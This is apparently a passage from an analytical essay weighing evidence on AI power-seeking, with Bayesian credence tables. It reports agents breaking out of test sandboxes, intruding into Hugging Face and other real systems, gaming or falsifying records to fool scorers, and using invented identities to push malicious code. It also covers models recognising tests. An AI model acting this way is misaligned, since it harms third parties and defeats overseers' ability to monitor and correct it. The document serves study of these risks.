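0.9375 × 0.7 × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − m) = 0.656

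and m cancels. For a low rate, the ratio is

0.9375 × [1 − 0.7 × (1 − m)] ÷ m

and m does not cancel. Starting from 0.60, credence in the thesis changes as follows.

| Probability that mistakes or corner-cutting produce a few cases (m) | Credence after a zero rate | Credence after a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.496 | 0.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.646 |
| 0.9 | 0.496 | 0.592 |

In these tests, a clean record is easy to interpret but apparent cases of power-seeking are not, the reverse of the situation with fossils. A clean record lowers credence in the thesis by the same amount however error-prone the models are. A handful of apparent cases could strongly support the thesis or count very slightly against it, so reviewers have to read them and work out what the model was trying to do.

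Gemini 2.5 Pro's record in SysAdmin belongs near the bottom of the table, because a model that takes on tasks it wasn't given would probably produce a few such cases anyway. The forbidden shortcuts in Instrumental Choices are harder to dismiss as mistakes, since nearly all of them served the task. But they may still be an eager assistant cutting corners, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. The middle row seems the most reasonable for these shortcuts, and it raises credence slightly.

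How much a zero rate counts as evidence also depends on the probability of a leak, which differs between models. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record in SysAdmin, but the paper explains that it never cheated on its tests because it gave up after four or five turns. The models that misbehaved were the ones that persisted longer. GPT-5.2, for example, deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns to configure a server. If the same lack of persistence kept Grok 4 Fast from seeking power, the probability of a leak was close to 0 whether or not the thesis is true, and its clean record is almost no evidence against the thesis. The clean records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Instrumental Choices count for more, because those models did the work, and GPT-5.5 turned down at least one shortcut that would have solved its problem.

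Even so, zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected rate of 1.03 percent in SysAdmin. If it took forbidden shortcuts at that rate, it would have an 18 percent chance of taking none in 168 runs.

### Whether models recognise the test

All these figures could be too low if models behave better when they know someone is testing them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The problem is worse for tests of propensity, because a model can pass them just by choosing the approved route.

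Azarm and colleagues tried to make their environment resemble real administration, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched all 1,680 transcripts and found 11 (0.65 percent) in which a model clearly showed awareness of a test. The model behaved well in ten of these. In one run with the official route blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The search could not detect suspicions that were in encrypted reasoning or never written down, so the true share may be much larger.

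Suppose that a model never takes the shortcut when it recognises a test, and that recognition is otherwise unrelated to the tendency to take the shortcut. If models silently recognised the test in half of the runs, the overall rate of 5.1 percent would mean a rate of 10.2 percent in the other half, which is still low. To hide a true rate of 50 percent, models would have to recognise the test in about nine runs out of ten. But the second assumption may well be false, because the systems most likely to seek power strategically may also be the best at spotting a test. In that case, a clean record is least reliable when it comes from a very capable model.

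Both studies allow a rough check on this. If models were behaving well because they thought they might be watched, telling them they were should make them behave better. In Instrumental Choices, models took 6 shortcuts with monitoring and 4 without it. In SysAdmin, there were 15 flagged tasks with a warning about a review and 14 without one. Neither difference is statistically significant, but there is no sign that the announced oversight made models hold back. The check can't rule out that models assumed they were always being watched, since an announcement would then make no difference.

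A more direct remedy is to make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary work. *AutoHoney* places honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, in real codebases instead of artificial settings.

Limited realism is a weakness of the whole field. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment. They judged the evidence for self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. They added that their selection may over-represent studies with striking positive findings, since null results attract less attention. They concluded that the evidence does not disconfirm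 the theoretical argument from instrumental convergence, because the tests have systematic gaps and the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

Their verdict on test recognition differs from the International AI Safety Report's. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the best study they reviewed found evidence against it. But they also say this rating is the most sensitive to how the evidence is scored, and they could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The models they covered are also older, so their rating is a weak reason to trust the clean records of 2026.

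The tests were also short. Azarm and colleagues say that ten tasks of up to 25 turns may not be enough for instrumental convergence to emerge, and they recommend tasks that last days or weeks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their scenarios had no live users, long-running memory or irreversible consequences. A model in such a test has little time to use any power it gains, so the test's short horizon could explain the model's restraint even if it can plan much further ahead.

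Longer tests would rule out short test length as an explanation for the absence of small-scale power-seeking. But Uuk and colleagues suspect that tests can provide only limited evidence about large-scale attempts to take control, because responsible researchers cannot give a dangerous system a realistic chance to succeed.

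## Unplanned incidents in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had broken into real computer systems, or tried to deceive real people, during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had designed these tests to measure power-seeking, but the agents acquired credentials, servers and internet access that their tasks did not require, so it may no longer be true that current models seldom seek power unprompted.

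### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they got onto the internet through an unknown flaw in a software service they all shared. They then found login credentials that users had left exposed online, and used these and further flaws to enter Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

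OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had turned the shared service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

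Most of the trouble began with tasks that probably had no solution. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they set out to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

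Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had done so, but did not have time to check the classifications closely. An agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass their test.

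They also knew that they were out of bounds. In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one went ahead anyway with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in July, before the investigators had published, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as social engineering.

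### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of one of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the system was real. An internal research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion.

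Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a booby-trapped piece of software, which required an account with an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, so the model tried several ways to get money to pay for a number. It then found a free email provider that would let it sign up, and it published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

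AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI, which tests models for the British government, had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious actions were part of one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into public software. The agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

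### Means to a task or lasting power

Many of these acts count as power-seeking whatever the agents' motives, because the definition depends only on whether an agent took more than its task needed. It doesn't distinguish steps towards finishing a task from steps towards power that would outlast it.

| Incident | Sought as a means to the task | Possible signs of lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Information about the scorer, solutions, internet access | Administrator access to an OpenAI service, a persistent account, general-purpose tools |
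| Claude in Anthropic's tests | Credentials, a company's data, money for a phone number | None reported |
| Agents in AISI's test | Approval for malicious code, through invented identities | Accounts and instructions left for later agents |

Some acts fit neither category. The investigators listed opportunistic exploration among the motives of 44 of the 100 agents, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

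Mythos 5's search for money is almost a textbook case of seeking a resource as a means. The model sought money only to get the phone number it needed for an email address, and stopped looking when it found another way to get the address. One of the main coordinators on the OpenAI message board similarly seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after the agents it had sent there found no connection to their targets. A system that valued access for its own sake, or expected it to be useful later, would have had a reason to keep going.

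Many agents also gave up their own chances for the benefit of others. Near the end of their budgets, some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but might reveal something about the scorer. Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted such a sacrifice. The sacrifices are not conclusive evidence against instrumental convergence, however, because an agent can help a group gain power without gaining any itself. The beneficiaries were mostly copies of the same model, and their gains included tools and access that agents with other tasks could use.

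Agents came closest to lasting power before and after the intrusion. Those events might be the best evidence on the subject, but outsiders have examined them least. In late June, according to OpenAI, agents obtained administrator rights over the shared service, created a persistent account on it and kept control until early July. Later agents obtained administrator credentials again on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know whether they used them. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure over the next six days, but the investigators' remit did not cover that period or the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

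The evidence on oversight is mixed. OpenAI's agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods. The agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, and they admit that the model, which took part in the attack, might have misled them. In AISI's test, an agent did try to deceive people. After someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

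Anthropic saw "no evidence" in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and by 31 August METR had not yet begun the independent review that Anthropic was planning. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the intended aims. Its later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is less reassuring, because it adds two alignment problems to the causes, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

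### Other causes of the same acts

Apparent power-seeking, like its absence, has several possible explanations. Any one of four causes could have produced acts like these even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, has the most direct support. OpenAI found that its research model had probed forbidden parts of its environment increasingly often during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. For example, one agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the timestamp and received the reward.

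Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its confinement and attacked outside companies' infrastructure. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Reward hacking can therefore be enough to produce such behaviour in a simulation, though this does not prove that it caused the real incidents.

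Misconfigured tests are another cause. Anthropic's models had a false belief about the internet, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its remit. AISI adds that the faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, because agents in some runs misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed.

Unclear scope explains some incidents better than others. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, but ExploitGym's instructions clearly allowed only one weakness.

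The fourth possibility is imitation. In a hacking exercise, a model plays an attacker, and Anthropic says Claude did what such exercises train human experts to do. OpenAI's agents may also have imitated one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

### What one case is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that these ordinary causes together produce an apparent case of power-seeking with probability 0.05, whether or not the thesis is true. In the base model, a true thesis produces real power-seeking with probability 0.0625. The probabilities of seeing at least one of the two are then

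P(case | thesis) = 1 − 0.9375 × 0.95 = 0.109

P(case | no thesis) = 0.05

The likelihood ratio is about 2.2, and one case raises credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.77. Without the ordinary causes, it would have raised credence to 1. The ratio for an absence does not change, because the chance that no ordinary cause operates is 0.95 on both sides and cancels:

(0.9375 × 0.95) ÷ 0.95 = 0.9375

Even after a case, the probability that real power-seeking took place is only 0.44. If investigators then show that reward hacking would have produced the case anyway, credence in the thesis falls back to 0.60. This is explaining away again, but here it lowers credence in the thesis, whereas finding a blocking condition raised it.

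How strongly an apparent case counts as evidence depends heavily on how often the ordinary causes produce one. Let m be the probability that they produce at least one apparent case in a given set of tests. The ratio in the base model is then 0.9375 + 0.0625 ÷ m. The last column of the table applies to systems in which neither low capability nor a short horizon blocks power-seeking. For those systems, the ratio is 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ m.

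| m | Credence after a case, base model | Credence after a case, capability and horizon ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A value of 0.05 is probably much too low for these incidents. ExploitGym contained many impossible tasks and gave some agents enough budget to work for days. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they could reason. Under these conditions, apparent power-seeking would be likely even if the thesis were false. A value of 0.5 or more seems reasonable, which puts credence between 0.60 and 0.65.

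A large number of runs also raises m. If mistakes and bad configurations caused an unauthorised intrusion in only one run in 20,000, we should still expect about seven in 141,006 runs, with a 99.9 percent chance of at least one. Anthropic's six cases are therefore almost no evidence for the thesis by themselves. They would be evidence if we had some reason to expect a different rate when the thesis is true.

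We also can't multiply the ratios for the three disclosures, because they aren't fully independent. Mythos 5 appears in two of them, all three come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and similar flaws in training may have caused all three. Treating them as independent cases, each with a ratio of 2.2, would raise credence to 0.94, but if they share all their causes, they count as one case and credence stays at 0.77. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are even less independent, since nearly all ran on one model and they were reading one another's messages.

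### Early confirmation or over-eagerness

People who see the incidents as early confirmation of the thesis can point out that the agents did much of what Omohundro predicted in 2008. The agents broke into other machines and acquired resources at other people's expense without being asked to. Agents assigned to attack different software converged on the same means, including credentials, internet access and allies. OpenAI's findings about training also fit the argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* that training could give a system power-seeking habits because they are useful.

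The convergence is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because the thesis is about agents with widely different goals. The agents' tasks differed, but most of those on the message board had the same final aim of getting a passing score from the same scorer. Much of their effort also went into a grading check that did not exist, which would be odd if they had been seeking power in general.

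The other reading is that the agents were too eager to complete their tasks. This explains most of the details, including the abandoned search for money and the sacrificed runs. It also explains why instructions matter so much. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents' propensity to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses. But agents may still have that propensity when they run without the prompt.

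OpenAI's own descriptions are consistent with both readings. Its technical report calls the actions a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent trying to pass a test can still work against the purpose of the people who set it.

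How strongly the incidents support the strong version of the thesis depends on whether reward hacking is a rival explanation or one way the strong version could come true. If developers eliminate reward hacking, the incidents will look like the result of a training fault. If ordinary training keeps rewarding systems for taking access they should not have, capable systems will seek power, as the strong version says. Suppose the probability that ordinary causes, including reward hacking, produce a case is 0.10 if the strong version is true and 0.05 if it is false. One case then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 and raises credence in the strong version to 0.82. Finding no case also counts for more than before, lowering credence to 0.57.

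The over-eager reading seems better supported for now, because nearly every motive that investigators have identified came from trying to score well on a test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for the strong version and even weaker evidence for Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They illustrate the weak version well, since internet access and stolen credentials were useful to agents with hundreds of different tasks.

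Current models seldom seek power. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and even in OpenAI's tests the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents. But the behaviour can become common when a capable model faces a task it cannot complete, as it did in about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs at AISI. It has also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to compromise the shared software service to get internet access.

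The incidents also affect how much the absence of power-seeking in other settings counts against the thesis. AI systems that can take over a company's servers are capable of small-scale power-seeking, and agents that build tools for their successors are looking some way ahead, even if much of their reasoning was short-sighted. If low capability and a short horizon no longer explain why such systems behave well in ordinary use, the only remaining explanations are training and goals. With the other two explanations removed, their good behaviour lowers credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.529 in the base model, instead of to 0.584.

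## Absence across successive model generations

As developers release better models, low capability and a short horizon should explain less of the absence of power-seeking. Its absence in a strong model therefore counts more against the thesis than its absence in a weak one. Suppose some parents keep biscuits on a high shelf. If their three-year-old never takes one, they learn nothing about whether he wants biscuits, because he can't reach the shelf. If he still takes none at ten, they have some reason to think he doesn't want them, though he may just be obeying a rule.

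### Task horizons from GPT-4 to Mythos

The best-known measure of this progress is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

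| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

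The first five rows come from METR's (2026) January table. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from an analysis METR published in March, and its interval comes from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the sixteen-hour figure covers only software tasks, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. At 80 percent success, the horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours.

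METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If only the unpublished tasks count, the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent, so some of the January figures are probably a little high. But corrections of this size hardly affect the overall trend, because the horizon grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview.

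In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, so its tendency to take access it shouldn't have interfered with measuring its ability.

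*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

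### What a task horizon leaves out

A task horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person would need to do it, not how far ahead a model plans. Models usually finish much faster than people, often because they can write a program in one go. Long tasks do require some foresight, since METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. But a model that completes twelve hours of human work may give no weight to anything that happens after the task ends, in which case it has no reason to gather power for later.

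The connection with capability is closer, though still loose. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR acknowledges, the tasks involve no other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An AI trying to take power from people would face opponents, scarce resources and severe penalties for failure, so its task horizon probably overstates its chances.

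Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. In those records, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

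The horizon may understate a model's ability to carry out small acts, since a model with a horizon of a few minutes might already have been able to add a login key to an administrator's account. But METR said in June that limits on current models' capability did more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

### A series of four models

The base model can represent this progress as a series of four systems. The probabilities for training and goals stay at 0.5 in all four, while those for low capability and a short horizon fall together. All these values are illustrative. For example, the probability of 0.95 for a horizon of 3.5 minutes does not come from a formula.

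| Model | Probability of low capability, and of a short horizon | Probability of the absence if the thesis is true | Credence in the thesis after the absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9994 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.584 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.558 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.529 |

For model C, for example, the probability that nothing blocks power-seeking is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, so the probability that power-seeking is absent is 0.84. Model A's good behaviour was almost certain whether or not the thesis is true, so it barely changes credence in the thesis.

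Credence in instrumental convergence stops falling at 0.529 because the effect of training and goals does not weaken as models become more capable. Low capability and a short horizon no longer explain the absence of power-seeking in model D, but there is still a 75 percent chance that training or unsuitable goals would keep it from seeking power. If the same training and goals carried over to a fifth model, or a fiftieth, its good behaviour would not lower credence any further.

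This floor depends on how likely the lasting explanations are. If training and goals each had a probability of 0.2, credence would fall to 0.351, and if each had 0.8, it would fall only to 0.590. If they were a single condition with probability 0.5, the floor would be 0.429. A link between capability and horizon would change how fast credence falls but not where it stops, since neither explanation still applies by model D.

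### Why the ratios do not multiply

Someone who treats the four models as four separate pieces of evidence will multiply their likelihood ratios:

0.9994 × 0.9375 × 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.59

That would lower credence in the thesis to 0.47. But multiplying is correct only if the absences are independent given the thesis, and they are not.

Suppose that conditions only lift with time, so that one that holds in a later model also held in every earlier one. If model D does not seek power because of its training, then the same training was already holding back A, B and C. The absence in D therefore implies the absence in the other three, and

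P(all four absences | thesis) = P(absence in D | thesis) = 0.75

The whole series lowers credence to 0.529, the same as D alone. Similarly, if a ten-year-old takes no biscuits because he has always disliked them, his parents learn nothing more from remembering that he took none at three.

An observer who updates as each model comes out will reach the same answer if she asks how probable each absence is given the earlier ones. For B, that probability is 0.9375 ÷ 0.9994, or 0.938. For C it is 0.84 ÷ 0.9375, or 0.896, and for D it is 0.75 ÷ 0.84, or 0.893. These ratios multiply to 0.75. Using 0.75 as the ratio for D would be a mistake, because most of the evidence it reflects has already lowered her credence.

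### When later models are harder to catch

Looking only at the latest model also assumes that testers are at least as likely to notice power-seeking in it as in earlier models. Redwood Research argues that clean results from safety tests justify a change in belief only if the tests reliably detect misalignment. Tests may miss misalignment because the model can evade them or because training has hidden the misaligned behaviour without removing it.

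Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a clean record in Instrumental Choices, shows signs of this problem. Anthropic's system card, quoted by Ivanov, says that the testing group Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of an early version. But Apollo did not think it could learn much from the result, because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested.

Suppose testers would certainly notice power-seeking in model C but would have only a 0.2 chance of noticing it in D. A clean record from D then has a ratio of 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95 and lowers credence only to 0.588, while C's clean record alone lowers it to 0.558. Both records together lower it to 0.552, so nearly all the evidence comes from C, the weaker model.

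After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. This is a better argument than Earl Warren's about sabotage, because it concerns a change from bad behaviour to good. Such a change would be a bad sign if concealment explained it better than improved training did, but outsiders would find it hard to tell which had caused it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

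### When new training changes the conditions

The conditions that prevent power-seeking do not always disappear in a fixed order. Developers change their methods between generations, and training that suppresses power-seeking in one model may not do so in the next. The absence of power-seeking in the new model can then provide new information, even if that model is no more capable than the old one.

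Suppose that the training condition holds with probability 0.5 for each of the four models, regardless of what happened before, while goals carry over and the other two conditions can lift but not return. The probability of seeing no power-seeking in any of the four models, if the thesis is true, then falls from 0.75 to 0.654, and credence in the thesis falls to 0.495. Multiplying all four ratios gives 0.47, but this would be right only if every condition started afresh with each model, so that the reason one model behaved well had no bearing on the next.

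The floor also falls. If each new model as capable as D is trained afresh, training will almost certainly fail in one of them eventually, so only goals can explain an unbroken record of absence. Credence then approaches 0.429.

Real changes in training are probably less complete, since developers reuse data and methods that worked. If there were only a 20 percent chance that the training condition started afresh between D and an equally capable successor, a second absence would lower credence from 0.529 to 0.521. If it certainly started afresh, credence would fall to 0.484. We therefore can't tell how much a new model's good behaviour adds as evidence without knowing how its training differed from its predecessor's, which companies do not always disclose.

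### Longer reinforcement learning

Training and goals might explain less of the absence of power-seeking in later models. Most of a language model's early training teaches it to predict text. At that stage, the model gains nothing from the effects of its words on the world, so it has no incentive to acquire power, although it may imitate people who seek it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for its results, which makes any step that helped produce them more likely in future. Gathering resources helps more on a task of several weeks than on one of a few minutes, so a model trained on many long tasks might learn to seek access in general. Longer reinforcement learning could weaken the restraint that other training had produced and give models goals that power serves.

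The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's research model probed forbidden areas more often as one training run went on. The small model that Alparslan and colleagues tested showed the opposite trend, but its reinforcement learning did not involve weeks of independent work. Habits that a model learns early by imitating helpful people may also be hard to train away, especially if acting decently rarely reduces its reward.

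Suppose that developers train a model as capable as D on very long tasks. If the erosion claim is right, training and goals each block power-seeking with a probability of only 0.1, and the probability of seeing no power-seeking if the thesis is true is 0.19. If the claim is wrong, that probability is still 0.75. If the new model shows no power-seeking, someone certain of the claim should lower her credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.22. Someone who gave the claim an even chance, independent of the thesis, should lower her credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.41 and in the claim from 0.50 to 0.38.

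The thesis is easier to test if its defenders predict that long reinforcement learning will erode a model's restraint. If the model still behaves well after such training, they cannot explain this by its restraint without admitting that the prediction was wrong.

Continued absence across generations counts against the strong version, because restraint that survives every change in training is more likely to be permanent. In the earlier example, learning that training is responsible for the absence lowered credence in the strong version to 0.484. Suppose that from then on nothing else is blocking power-seeking, and that the effect of training has a 20 percent chance of wearing off with each new generation if the strong version is true, but never wears off if it is false. After five more generations without power-seeking, the likelihood ratio is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and credence in the strong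 version falls to 0.235. Credence in the weak version does not fall.

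## How researchers have read the absence

Researchers disagree about what the good behaviour of current models shows. Some now think the strong version of the thesis is probably false, while others have hardly changed their minds. Few of them give numbers, and those numbers are informed judgements, not measurements. The main texts were written before the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their authors might write parts of them differently now.

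### Readers who expect good behaviour to last

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga makes one of the largest updates, arguing that AI companies are already succeeding, on the whole, in making models do what their developers intend. The blogger is "fairly convinced" of this, and increasingly so, but gives no probability. A later note calls one passage naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

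The argument relies mainly on the training explanation. According to agarriga, models learn what is good and bad from their training text, and further training quickly pushes them towards the good. In a test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader bought shares on inside information when its colleagues pressed it for results. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0 percent when the system prompt strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when the prompt strongly encouraged it, which suggests that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. agarriga expects such obedience to last because each generation of models can help supervise the next.

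Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three co-founders of the company Mechanize, also credit training. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI built with present methods will have alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues write that this theory "would most naturally predict" that we would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, yet we rarely if ever do, even though millions of people use AI every day.

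Their reasoning assumes that the absence would be improbable if the theory were true. The early texts give little support for this assumption, since Bostrom expected an unfriendly AI to behave well while it was weak. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the absence would be likely even if the theory were true. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call language models noisy evidence because developers trained them repeatedly until they said friendly things. On that view, a model is almost as likely to seem friendly whatever its goals, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

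Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would justify suspecting anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't believe it without specific evidence. However, a generous coworker and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies aren't evidence either way. Years of harmless cookies would be evidence, but only against a poisoner who would have struck by now. We eat the cookies because we know that very few people poison their colleagues, and the two sides disagree about the equivalent prior for AI.

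Barnett and colleagues have a better case against how Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as exactly what their theory predicts. If these lapses support the theory, then by conservation of expected evidence, friendly behaviour must count slightly against it. The lapses also support the theory only if they are more likely under it than under its rivals. Barnett and colleagues deny that they are, because they see all six kinds as distinctly human rather than alien.

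### A low credence that owes little to the absence

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give one of the few explicit numbers, putting the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Someone who started at 0.60 would need a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 1,500 to reach 0.1%, whereas the absence in the base model has a ratio of 0.9375. The absence therefore can't account for their figure, which comes mostly from their view of how neural networks learn.

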